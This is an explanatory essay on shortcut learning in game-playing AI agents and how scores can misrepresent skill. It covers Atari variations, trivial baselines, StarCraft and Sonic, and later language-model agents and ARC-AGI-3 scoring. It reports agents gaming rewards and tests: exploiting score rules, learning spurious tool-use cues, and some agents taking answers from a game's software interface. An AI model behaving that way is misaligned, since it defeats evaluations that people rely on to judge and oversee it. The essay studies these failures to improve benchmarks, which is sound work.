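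Freeway is perhaps the clearest example. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. In Delfosse and colleagues' experiments, a pixel agent scored 33.6 in the original game, compared with 29.6 for humans and 0 for random play. One HackAtari variation stops the cars, so a person can cross without timing anything, but Blüml and colleagues report that agents fail even at this.

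This result rules out the explanation that the agents scored well by holding the joystick up and ignoring the traffic. An agent that did this would do at least as well with the cars stopped, unless one was in its way. The agents must therefore have been responding to the cars. They may have learned to step forward when the traffic formed certain patterns, and stationary cars would never form the next pattern. Such a policy involves some skill at avoiding cars, but it lacks the simpler rule that an empty road is safe to cross.

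**Kangaroo** has a different kind of shortcut. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. According to Delfosse and colleagues, punching monkeys earns more than climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and fight. Their unguided SCoBots averaged 2,777 points without completing the level. That score is 0.91 on a scale where random play is 0 and the human score is 1.

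Another variation used by Blüml and colleagues removes the enemies. This makes the climb safer, but an agent that relies on punching monkeys for points can no longer do so. The score is not a fair measure here, because even a player who climbs well loses the points from punching monkeys. It would be better to record whether the agent reaches the joey. Delfosse and colleagues measured level completion in their own Kangaroo experiments, which let them distinguish high-scoring agents from successful ones.

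Simplifying the game by removing enemies can also make the test less informative. In an empty corridor, the jumper might stand still because nothing prompts it to jump, and the fighter because nothing prompts it to fight. Both would fail, although only the jumper took a shortcut. The variation with tall, weak enemies distinguishes the two agents because it still requires fighting, the intended skill.

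### How fair was the comparison with people?

The human results help show whether the variations really are simplifications. If people had also done worse, the agents' drops would be weak evidence of shortcuts. Of the 160 people who took part, the researchers kept the data from 128, though they also give this number as 134 without explaining the difference. If each person played only one game, there were about eight or nine people per game.

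Several features of the study favoured the human players. As in River Raid, their practice on the original game could have raised their scores even if the variation was no easier. A control group that played the original game twice would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

People may also have known what was different. In the sample page that Blüml and colleagues reproduce from the human study, the instructions state the change. A player who is told that the cars have stopped can work out, before starting, that it is safe to cross. The agents had no way to receive this information. People could also learn from their mistakes while playing the variation, whereas the agents' policies were fixed.

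Because of these differences, the comparison is between an informed person who is still learning and an uninformed agent that has stopped learning. The differences don't explain why the agents got worse. A tester could make the conditions more alike by letting agents practise briefly on the variation. At 60 frames per second, 25 minutes of play is 90,000 frames, less than half a percent of the 20 million on which Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents. An agent that recovered in that time probably had most of the skill already.

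### Easy for people, strange for a network

A change to a game can be easy for a person to handle but unfamiliar to a neural network. People know that a stopped car is still a car, but a network that has seen only moving traffic may respond to stopped cars in ways unrelated to how it crossed the road before. Its failure would then show that it is fragile but would not identify a shortcut.

The collapse of the River Raid agents under new colours makes this objection hard to dismiss. The pixel agents in Delfosse and colleagues' study saw the game in greyscale, and to such agents a new colour is only a different shade of grey. If a different shade can ruin an agent's play, a paddle that stops moving might too.

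Delfosse and colleagues note that colours are irrelevant in Pong but that Ms. Pac-Man players need them to distinguish vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones. Recolouring the ghosts could therefore remove information that a skilled player uses, and an agent that failed might have been relying on the right cue. A tester has to check whether colour matters in each game before treating a colour change as harmless.

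Because people cope with simplified versions of a game and agents don't, Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts and that training and testing in the same game is not enough to produce human-like intelligence. The second conclusion is well supported, because an agent that can't cross a road when the traffic stops has not learned to cross roads the way people do, whatever the reason for its failure.

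How well the evidence supports the first conclusion depends on what counts as a shortcut. Under Geirhos and colleagues' broad definition, a policy that depends on particular shades of grey would qualify. The definition used here also requires that the agent succeed without the intended skill. A River Raid agent may have learned to steer and shoot well, but only in the original colours. That is a serious limitation, but it would not be a shortcut under the narrower definition, because the agent would be using the intended skill.

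It helps to change the game in a way that would disturb a competent agent as little as possible, because a failure is then stronger evidence of a shortcut. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a tester thinks a Pong agent is equally likely to follow the opponent's paddle or to follow the ball but be easily upset by changes. If hiding the opponent makes the first kind of agent fail 90% of the time and the second kind 60%, one failure raises the probability of the shortcut only from 50% to 60%. If a gentler change still makes the first kind fail 90% of the time but the second only 10%, one failure raises that probability from 50% to 90%.

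It also helps to predict how the agent will fail. The next table gives predictions for three kinds of Pong agent.

| Change | Follows the ball | Follows the opponent's paddle | Upset by anything unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colour for the opponent | Plays as before | May lose track of the paddle | Plays badly |
| Opponent hidden | Plays as before | Plays badly | Plays badly |
| Opponent stops after its shot | Plays as before | Returns flat shots, misses steep ones | May miss any shot |
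| Opponent drawn 12 pixels too high | Plays as before | Aims too high | May miss in any direction |

The last change would be especially informative because the error should grow in proportion to the shift. In the earlier formula, drawing the opponent's paddle 12 pixels too high moves the agent's aim up by 12w pixels. By trying several shifts, a tester could estimate w from where the agent puts its paddle, even if the agent still returned the ball. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, this would show what the agent was following, not just that something had gone wrong.

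### Testing more changes at once

Other researchers have started to test new kinds of agent on HackAtari's variations. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trained agents on 13 original Atari games, with five runs per method, then evaluated them on modified versions. Such tests are a useful addition to the usual score, but they have to include harmless changes as well as ones that break a suspected shortcut.

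*Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested two kinds of agent in Breakout on all 25 combinations of five player colours and five block colours, and averaged the scores over 30 episodes. Testing every combination can show whether an agent fails with one particular colour or only when the player and the blocks look alike, which a single recoloured game can't show.

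Such sets are harder to create by overwriting memory, because testers have to find the right numbers and keep changing them while the game runs. *JAXtari* (2026) instead lets researchers edit a game's source code, combine several modifications and run many of them quickly. In Pong, a tester could combine the opponent that stops moving with each of several colour changes. If the agent followed the ball in every colour and failed only once the opponent stopped, the failure would be hard to attribute to the game's unfamiliar look.

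## What does a high score say about skill?

Most people learn about a game-playing agent from its score in the ordinary game, often given as a percentage of a person's score. By that measure, the agent that jumps past ten enemies is better than a person who fights them.

### Calculating human level

Raw scores are hard to compare across games, because one game awards a single point for a success and another awards thousands. Researchers therefore often use the human-normalised score, a scale on which random play is 0 and a reference human is 1, or 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for DQN, an early agent that learned many Atari games from the screen:

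(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In the corridor, a random player gets past an enemy about 25% of the time, nearly always by jumping, so its expected score is about 0.34. Suppose the reference human only fights, as well as the fighter does, and scores 5.86. The jumper's normalised score is then

(7.62 − 0.34) / (5.86 − 0.34) = 1.32

or 132% of human level, although it can't reliably defeat a single enemy.

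Masking the jump for every player lowers the jumper's score to 0.03. A random player choosing among the three remaining actions also scores 0.03, and the human still scores 5.86, so the jumper's normalised score is zero. This calculation requires measuring the random player again with the jump masked. With the old random score of 0.34, the jumper's normalised score would be slightly below zero, making it look worse than random even though it now plays exactly like a random player. Blüml and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring random play separately in each modified Atari game.

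The human score can change too, as it did in River Raid when the researchers restricted firing. The next table applies the formula to IMPALA, the highest-scoring agent in that test, using the average score of the study's own participants.

| Version of the game | Human score from | IMPALA's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1,820% |
| Fire restricted | Original | 60% |
| Fire restricted | Fire restricted | 9% |

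The last two rows describe the same play. The 60% figure is too high because people scored over five times as much in the restricted version.

Blüml and colleagues took the human scores for their overall results from earlier work with expert players. On that scale, IMPALA stayed above human level on average across the modified games, even though it lost more than half its performance in most of the games that people also played. An agent that starts at many times human level can lose most of its lead and still finish above 100%, so the drop is worth reporting as well as the final percentage.

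### How good was the human?

Google Research describes the human player whose scores DQN was compared with as a professional games tester. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) call the same player a beginner and argue that calling an agent superhuman for beating this player is misleading. They collected world records for 58 Atari games. On the usual scale, the median record was about 4,400%, compared with about 200% for Rainbow, then a leading agent.

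"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" proposed normalizing scores against the human world record instead of the usual human score. This lowered Rainbow's median score to 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games. The median fell to 2.6% with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal when the agent lost a life. The paper's improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, reached a median of 3.1% with no time limit and beat four records.

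Some of the low scores came from behaviour that looks like a shortcut. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent spent the whole game collecting the same bonus. Toromanoff and colleagues found similar loops in four other games. In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock pins down one at a time. Its training had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so the large reward for a series of strikes counted no more than the reward for a single pin.

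A world record is a demanding reference, but it is not quite comparable to an agent's score, because a record is someone's best result over many attempts and an agent's score is usually an average. In the corridor, a person who only fights defeats all ten enemies in 35% of runs, and so has a 99% chance of at least one perfect score in ten runs. Measured against that record of 10, the jumper's average is 75% and the record holder's own average is 57%. The jumper looks less impressive on this stricter scale but still ranks above the fighter. A better human reference therefore corrects exaggerated claims about human level but does not expose the shortcut.

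A score also depends on playing time. People set many of the records over several hours, while researchers commonly stopped agents after 5 or 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where the agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so an agent scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit and ended a game only after five minutes without reward or, in practice, after 100 hours.

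Agents have improved a lot since 2019. Blüml and colleagues write that by 2020 they had reached superhuman performance in all Atari games, evidently by the usual standard. Against world records, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four later agents with medians between about 25% and 51%. These are far above 3%, but even the best of these agents got no more than about halfway to the record in half of the games. The comparison over time is rough. *GDI* (2021), which makes the same kind of comparison, takes most scores from each method's original paper, and those papers may not have followed the stricter rules. For Rainbow, the rules alone had cut the median by more than a third.

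### Playing without looking

Random play is an easy baseline to beat. In the corridor, a program that only presses jump scores 7.62, the same as the trained jumper, and nobody would call that program skilled. Comparing an agent with simple programs like this takes little effort and can show how little skill a score requires.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), the first large Atari benchmark, compared five learning agents with three trivial players on 55 games. One trivial player acted at random. Another held a single action for the whole game, with the reported score taken from whichever action did best. The third chose a fixed action 95% of the time and acted at random otherwise. For a few games, the paper also gives the average score over five plays by a person who had never played Atari before.

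| Game | Best learning agent | Random | One action | Nearly one action | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 987 | 288 | 650 | 338 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 108 | 160 | 451 | 156 |
| Freeway | 19.1 | 0 | 21.0 | 22.5 | – |
| Centipede | 8,804 | 2,805 | 16,527 | 8,937 | – |
| Tennis | −0.1 | −24.0 | 0 | −0.3 | – |

A trivial player had the best score in 15 of the 55 games. In Tennis, the winning policy was to do nothing, which avoids losing any points. In Seaquest, the nearly constant player reached about 710% of human level by the formula above, because the human beginner barely did better than random play. Bellemare and colleagues say they did not intend their human scores as accurate benchmarks.

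The learning agents of 2012 were simple by later standards, which partly explains their defeats. The same study tested two search programs that simulated the game ahead before choosing each action. At least one of them beat both the learning agents and the trivial players in 49 of the 55 games. In Asterix, the better search program scored 290,700. In most Atari games, therefore, much higher scores are possible than those of the trivial players.

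In Freeway, neither search program scored above 0.4, while the player that held one action (presumably up) scored 21 without looking at the traffic. That is about 70% of the human score of 29.6 from Delfosse and colleagues' later experiments, though the comparison is only approximate because the conditions were different.

A program can also memorise a longer sequence. Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), where they tested the Brute, a program that relies on the game being deterministic. In the ordinary version of Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909, about twice DQN's 3,501. With sticky actions, the Brute scored only 308, while DQN scored 3,123. A reader who saw only the ordinary scores would wrongly conclude that the Brute was the better player.

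### Running right in Sonic

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) tested agents on levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games. An agent earned points for how far right it got, up to 9,000 for reaching the end of a level, and up to 1,000 more for speed. It had a million time steps, each about a fifteenth of a second, to practise on each of 11 test levels. Its score was the average over all its runs in that time.

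One of the competitors, JERK, used no neural network and took no input from the screen. It moved right for 100 steps, jumping now and then. If this earned no further reward, it moved left for 70 steps, jumping periodically, and then went right again. It stored the sequence of actions that led to the furthest point in each run, and over time it replayed the best sequence in a growing share of its runs.

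| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 |
| JERK | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 |
| PPO, after practice on other Sonic levels | 3,128 |
| People | 7,438 |

JERK beat PPO on 7 of the 11 levels and Rainbow on 4. The researchers attribute its success over PPO to its perfect memory and to an exploration strategy that suits Sonic. That strategy came from people who already knew that running and jumping to the right is a good way to start.

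The benchmark used a weak form of sticky actions, which sometimes delayed an action by a single frame, or a sixtieth of a second. That delay probably matters little to a program that holds right for several seconds.

People scored almost four times as much as JERK, so running and jumping blindly is a poor way to play these levels. JERK's result is therefore better evidence about PPO than about the benchmark. A million steps were evidently too few for PPO to learn much that a simple script couldn't do.

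### Winning StarCraft battles by the clock

The equivalent result for SMAC, the set of 14 StarCraft II battles, is more damaging to the benchmark. By 2022, the best algorithms won nearly every battle in most of its scenarios. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) then trained open-loop policies, agents that could observe only which unit they controlled and how many steps had passed.

The researchers used two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. With MAPPO, the blind agents did as well as sighted ones in several battles, and in others they did worse but still won often. At least one of the algorithms found a good blind policy in all but four of the benchmark's battles. One of those four was "corridor", where the designers wanted six units to block a narrow passage. The battle designed to require kiting did have a good blind policy, so agents can apparently learn when to shoot and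 retreat from the clock alone.

This was possible because each battle began with the same units in the same places, and the computer opponent behaved predictably enough. Ellis and colleagues conclude that SMAC may require action sequences that are hard to discover, but mostly doesn't require agents to adapt to different situations.

The blind agents' success doesn't prove that the sighted agents ignored what they saw. To investigate this, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict trained QMIX agents' estimates of future reward from the time step alone. The typical error was below 12% of the average estimate in all but one of the scenarios they tested. This suggests that the observations made little difference to those estimates, but it is weaker evidence about the agents' choices, because an estimate could fall steadily during a battle even if the choice of target depended on what the agent saw.

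The replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes the units and starting positions in every battle and gives each unit type its own sight and attack range. Blind agents could not learn a good policy on any of its maps, including those where sighted agents won often.

Researchers still use the original SMAC. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports SMAC in its main results and adds a short test on SMACv2, where its agents won 0.3% of battles in one scenario. These agents trained for only 287,000 steps, less than 3% of the 10 million that Ellis and colleagues allowed, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method could perform with more training. The paper lists the gap as a limitation and notes that agents see the same units repeatedly in the original SMAC.

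### What a strong trivial baseline reveals

If a program that ignores the screen can reach a certain score, the test doesn't require using the screen to reach that score. But an agent with the same score or a lower one may still be skilled. The fighter in the corridor, for example, can fight, even though it scores lower than the program that always jumps.

Comparing the trivial score with the best known score, as well as with the agent's, helps show whether a benchmark can measure skill. In several SMAC battles, the blind agents matched the best agents available, so those battles were of little use for measuring it. In Sonic, the script scored close to some learning algorithms but far below people, so the benchmark could still be used to tell good play from bad.

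Bellemare and colleagues suggest building this comparison into the score by normalising it so that the worst of 37 trivial players gets 0 and the best gets 1. The trained jumper scores exactly 1 on this scale and the fighter 0.77. Unlike the human-normalised score, this shows that the jumper has learned nothing beyond what a single button achieves, but it still doesn't show that the fighter has a skill the jumper lacks.

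A game can still have shortcuts even if trivial players score badly on it. In Pong, holding one action loses 21–0, the worst possible result, but agents with excellent scores turned out to be following the opponent's paddle. Trivial players are good at exposing action shortcuts and memorised sequences, but they miss cue shortcuts, because an agent that takes one uses the screen and a blind program can't imitate it.

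### Is a shortcut good play?

The jumping agent's developers could reply that its score hides no flaw, because whatever the rules allow counts as skill. On this view, jumping is allowed in the corridor, the agent found the best policy available, and a person who insists on fighting is playing worse.

Many human players take the same attitude. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as quickly as possible, often use glitches to skip whole sections of a game. Finding and performing these glitches can take great skill, and other players admire speedrunners for it.

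AlphaGo's Move 37 also supports this view. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play it only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. He says the move helped win the game and is now part of Go knowledge.

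By playing against itself, AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then abandoned some of them for its own. According to Silver, top players now study the new sequences. A test that scored Go skill by how closely a player followed convention would have marked down some of AlphaGo Zero's best ideas.

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs like this and harmful exploits. If so, we can't tell a breakthrough from an exploit by how the agent arrived at it. Surprise is a poor guide too, because both surprise people.

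The opposing view is that a score is evidence only of the ability it was meant to measure. People use game scores to judge other things, such as whether a training method can teach coordination or planning. On this view, the jumper's score of 7.62 is no evidence that it can fight, even if the jump is clever.

Move 37 doesn't really count against this view. AlphaGo's makers claimed that it could win at Go, and the move helped it beat one of the best players in the world. The move broke with convention but didn't let AlphaGo avoid any part of the task, whereas the jump lets the agent avoid exactly what the corridor's designers wanted to test.

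### When the shortcut is the result

For game testers, an agent that finds an exploit has succeeded. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at the games company Electronic Arts, compares learning agents with the scripted ones that testers commonly use. A scripted agent follows a navigation mesh, a map of the routes that developers expect characters to take. In a level where a missing collision mesh left a hole in a wall, the scripted agent kept to those routes and never found the hole. The learning agent, which was rewarded for moving towards its goal and penalised for moving away, soon learned to walk through it.

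Another level had five places where a player would get stuck. The researchers plotted where the agents were when their time ran out, and could see all five on the map. A navigation mesh rarely covers such places, because developers don't expect players to reach them.

In both levels, the useful result was where the agents went. The testers could not have identified the hole from a high score alone, because an agent could also score well by learning the intended route thoroughly. The researchers' heat maps of the agents' positions made the difference easy to see.

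The paper also proposes using training time to estimate how hard a level would be for people. Shortcuts could distort this estimate, because an agent may quickly master a level with a hole in the wall, while a person who assumes the wall is solid takes the long way round. It would be sensible to check the heat map before trusting the estimate.

### Naming the ability

Much of the disagreement over whether an agent plays well goes away once people specify the ability they claim it has. In the corridor example, both sides could agree on all of the following.

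| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The jumper gets through this corridor more often than the fighter | True | It succeeds in 60% of runs, against 35% |
| The jumper can defeat enemies | Unsupported | It plays like a random player without the jump |
| The jumper would get through a corridor with a low ceiling | False | It has no other way past an enemy |
| The training method can find a high-scoring policy | True | No policy in this corridor scores more |
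| The corridor tests fighting | False | An agent can do better without it |

Speedrunners commonly keep separate records for runs with and without glitches, so nobody has to decide whether using a glitch is real skill. A record in either category is evidence of a particular ability, which is clear from the category's name.

"Superhuman" can mean several things. Rainbow scored higher than DQN's reference human in many games and beat the world record in two. Neither comparison tests whether it could cope with a slightly different game. Blüml and colleagues can accept these high scores, because their main claim is that human-level scores in the training game don't imply human-like reasoning.

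Some disagreements are about more than words. People who agree that the River Raid agents scored badly under restricted fire can still disagree about why, which only further experiments could settle. They can also disagree about which ability a game should measure. A Kangaroo agent that punches monkeys instead of climbing is good at collecting points, but whether that makes it good at Kangaroo depends on how the result will be used.

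If a competition's published rules allowed an exploit, it seems fair to give the prize to the agent that used it and change the rules for next year. But it would be a mistake to cite that prize as evidence of the skill the organisers had in mind.

### What to report with a score

A useful report would first state what ability the researchers claim the agent has, because readers need this to judge everything else. It would then give the raw scores of the agent, random play, the best trivial policy and the reference human. It would also say who the human was, how long they practised and whether their score is an average or a record. There is little excuse for leaving out trivial policies, because they need little or no training, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues estimate that training one algorithm on the full set of Atari games takes more than a year on a single graphics processor.

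The report should also state the test conditions, especially the time limit, the available actions, any sticky actions and whether the agent trained on the same levels. A single average across many games can mislead. Bellemare and colleagues found that one learning method looked much better than the others on average, entirely because of its score in Zaxxon. A median avoids this problem but hides how badly the agent does in its worst games. Bellemare and colleagues suggest showing the share of games in which the agent reaches each level of performance. The full table of scores can go in an appendix.

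Finally, the report should include at least one measure that tracks the claimed ability more closely than the score does, and the result of a test that removes the suspected shortcut. A short version for the corridor jumper might look like this.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Claimed ability | Defeating enemies at close range |
| Average score | 7.62 out of 10 |
| Random play | 0.34 |
| Best single action | 7.62, by always jumping |
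| Human who only fights | 5.86 on average |
| Human-normalised score | 132% |
| Test levels | Identical to the training level |
| Enemies defeated | None |
| Human-normalised score with the jump masked for all players | 0% |

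## Do agents built on language models take shortcuts too?

Agents built on language models also take shortcuts, but usually for different reasons than the corridor jumper. The jumper learned to rely on jumping because jumping earned reward over many runs of a single game. A language model is trained on a huge amount of text before it plays the game, and it often plays without further training. Its shortcuts are more likely to come from what it learned earlier, from notes it has written, or from the software that connects it to the game.

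### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text, and often images, but outputs only text. To play a game, it needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its actions. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for browser games. At each step, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the rules, the controls, the task and a record of recent rounds. The model reasons in writing and picks one action, which the harness converts into key presses or mouse movements. The game normally pauses while the model reasons, so slow reasoning doesn't put the model at a disadvantage.

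The agents in *Is this machine playing?* received text instead of pictures. A program described every object on a simulated island, including its position, size and colour, and the agents answered with one of six commands, such as jump, pick up or throw. Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the model's conversation. Only the agent's own files carried over, among them a diary of events and a file of techniques and beliefs. The model's internal settings never changed, so whatever an agent learned on the island had to be in those files.

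This way of playing should make some shortcuts less likely. A model that has never trained on a particular version of Pong can't have learned from that game that the opponent's paddle reveals the ball's height. It has also learned from text what ladders and doors are for. And it can read instructions, so the corridor's designers could write that the aim is to defeat the enemies.

One of the island agents rejected a shortcut it had taken. After recording a run of 50 juggling catches, it noticed that the cycles were too short for the cube to have left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. However, no score depended on the record, so the agent lost nothing by cancelling it.

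A language model may also take a shortcut by recognising a test from its training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a check of Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, which use numbers to stand for colours. The prompt mentioned neither the puzzles' name nor the colour code, but the model's reasoning used the right colours. The foundation concludes that the model's training data included many of these puzzles. This means the puzzles were less new to the model than their designers had hoped, though it doesn't prove that the model had seen the answers.

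### Erasing what an agent wrote

The main experiment in *Is this machine playing?* put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on the island for 30 hours each, with no goal. One of them investigated the mid-jump throw, which had surprised the island's designers, by comparing a throw in mid-air with one from the ground at the same settings. It guessed that the block picks up the jump's speed, then predicted that a throw made while falling would fall short, which it did. The paper credits six agents with discovering the technique, but also counts seven whose notes record it.

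The researchers then gave each agent an hour on each of several goals and compared it with new agents that had the same model but empty notes. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the 13 new ones. Three experienced agents and more than half of the new ones failed when the goal was to throw a block onto the Spire, the island's highest point, without climbing any platform.

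To test whether the notes were responsible, the researchers deleted every mention of the mid-jump throw from one agent's files. The agent then took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

Erasing the notes is an ablation that removes knowledge but leaves every action available. The edited agent could still jump and throw, and the simulator still added the jump's speed to the block. The agent had only lost its record that combining the two was useful, so the edit slowed it down instead of stopping it. This showed that the agent's quick success depended on something it had written down. Masking the jump would have tested whether the agent needed to jump. The edit also left the model's general knowledge of physics intact, but that knowledge was evidently not enough to make the trick obvious, since most new agents failed to reach this goal within the hour.

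A second edit had a more selective effect. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers of five, but throwing a rock hard enough creates more. After the researchers erased every mention of this, another agent's average fell from six towers to two, the most the original blocks allow. Its results on the other three goals stayed the same, so it is unlikely that the editing just confused the agent. The samples are small, however, since the researchers chose only three agents to edit and ran each version five times per goal.

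Notes can also hurt an agent's performance. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and erasing the note significantly increased the height of the agent's towers. An agent that believes placing doesn't work has little reason to try it, so a false note can last, just as a rarely chosen action stays rare in training.

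The first agent's notes on the mid-jump throw were true, but they apparently led it to use the throw where another method was better. When the goal was to put as many objects as possible on the Spire, the agent got more onto it after losing those notes. The researchers think it went back to placing the objects, which is slower but more reliable.

### How reliable does a cue have to be?

Some language-model agents are trained with reinforcement learning, and they can then pick up cue shortcuts much as the Pong agents did. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable a cue has to be before this happens, using tools rather than games. A fairly small model, with seven billion parameters, learned to answer 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it could run Python code. The researchers added an irrelevant cue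 to the factual questions, such as an instruction to put the final answer between two tags. They then tested whether adding the same cue to a mathematics problem made the model search the web.

The cue raised the search rate from 1.7% to 23.4% on the harder of two sets of problems. Yang and colleagues then weakened the link between the cue and searching by changing how often the cue appeared with questions that needed a search.

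| Share of cued training examples that went with search | Rise in searches, harder problems | Rise in searches, easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The cue carries no information about which tool to use at 50%, but it carries some at 70%, which the model seems to have ignored. Yang and colleagues found a sharp drop between 80% and 70%, but they tested one cue and trained the model once at each level, for only 30 steps. The threshold may be different for other cues or longer training, and there is even less reason to expect the same number in a game.

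The model also had to be good at using the tool. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics barely moved. Cues attached to the mathematics problems did not meaningfully increase how often it ran code on factual questions. The shortcut therefore formed around a skill the model had learned, unlike the corridor jumper's shortcut, which replaced a skill. The wording of the cue mattered too. When the researchers attached labels to the factual questions, one that looked like a web index raised searches by up to 39.2 points, while those that looked like part of a Python program raised them by at most 3.5 points. An agent that starts without language would have no basis for treating the two kinds of label differently.

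As in Pong, the problem may not show up in the ordinary score. With one of the cues, the model searched on 9.5% of the harder problems instead of 1.8%, but its accuracy only fell from 57.8% to 56.4%. An unnecessary search often does no harm, because the model can ignore the result. When the researchers had another model judge each tool call and subtracted reward for the unnecessary ones, the cue's effect almost disappeared.

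### Good designs without good reasons

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether agents can reach a good result for the right reason. The agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts. It can test 200 drones in at most ten batches, then submits a final design and a report explaining it. In some scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so the drones that return tend to have damaged antennas. An agent that sees only the survivors may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes things worse.

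The best of 30 models reached a survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning, and the marks were close to zero even among designs good enough to win. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents found these designs largely by trial and error, so the survival rate doesn't measure understanding. A low mark could also mean the agent left its reasons out of the report. But that mark was the only part of the report's grade that predicted how well a design held up in the final test, so it seems to have measured something real.

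Some agents took answers from the game's software interface instead of from experiments, until the researchers patched it.

### Checking the game instead of the screen

Checking success properly matters more when agents can inspect software. Ouyang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks for these agents judge success by recognising text in screenshots or by using another model to evaluate the result, and both methods can be wrong. GameWorld, which covers 34 browser games and 170 tasks, instead reads the game's internal variables, such as the score, the player's coordinates and the number of lives left. A program compares the relevant values with the task's target after every step.

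A check like this could have exposed the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack, but not necessarily phantom crafting in Minecraft, where the item did reach the inventory. Designers still have to choose the right variable to check. In the corridor, the jumper would pass a check on the player's position but fail one on the number of enemies defeated.

GameWorld checks only the outcome, not how the agent reached it. An agent that loses all its lives restarts within the same step limit and keeps credit for the furthest it got. This prevents one early mistake from ruining a competent run, but it also reduces the penalty for reckless play.

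### How ARC Prize screened its games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has to find out by acting what the controls do and how to win. Such games are vulnerable to brute force, because a program can keep trying actions until something works. In August 2025, ARC Prize conceded that some games in a preview version were "too friendly to random search". The preview's rules also permitted this approach. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the organisers ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, and an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game.

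For the full version, the foundation screened the games by playing them at random. A game passed one check if random play beat none of its levels within 50,000 steps. A longer check ran for a million steps but exempted the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. Another program mapped the states a player could reach and the actions connecting them, then used the map to calculate or bound the chance of winning at random. The foundation allowed at most 1 win in 10,000 tries. It was evidently more lenient with tutorials, because *ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the method with a first level that random play beats once in 355 tries.

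This kind of screening guards against luck but not every simple strategy. A random player would get past all ten enemies in the corridor about once in a million runs, so the corridor would easily meet the limit. But a program that only presses jump gets through in 60% of runs.

Liew (2026) claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that the 25 public games have this weakness, and that unintelligent strategies such as repeating one action can solve all of them. The claim needs independent confirmation. Ten of the games can supposedly be solved with a single blind action, but Liew's own random player scored zero. In one game, an error message appeared just before each win, and Liew hasn't confirmed what caused the win. Some of the results may therefore reflect software faults rather than easy puzzles.

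The foundation bases official scores only on private games, which are harder than the public ones and deliberately different. It has released an open-loop policy that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human actions.

The scoring also discourages brute force. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The foundation stops agents at five times the person's action count, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, so a lucky win in a tutorial adds little.

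The limit of 1.15 keeps one exploit from distorting the average. Suppose a person needs 20 actions and an agent finds a trick that takes 2. Without the limit, the agent would score 100 times the human level. With it, the agent scores about 1.32, and a further rule stops the extra credit from making up for levels it didn't finish. The trick still earns full marks for that level, because the formula doesn't detect exploits.

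### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same private games. When the benchmark came out in March, the best model had scored 0.50%.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so the model can keep using them. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort.

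| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
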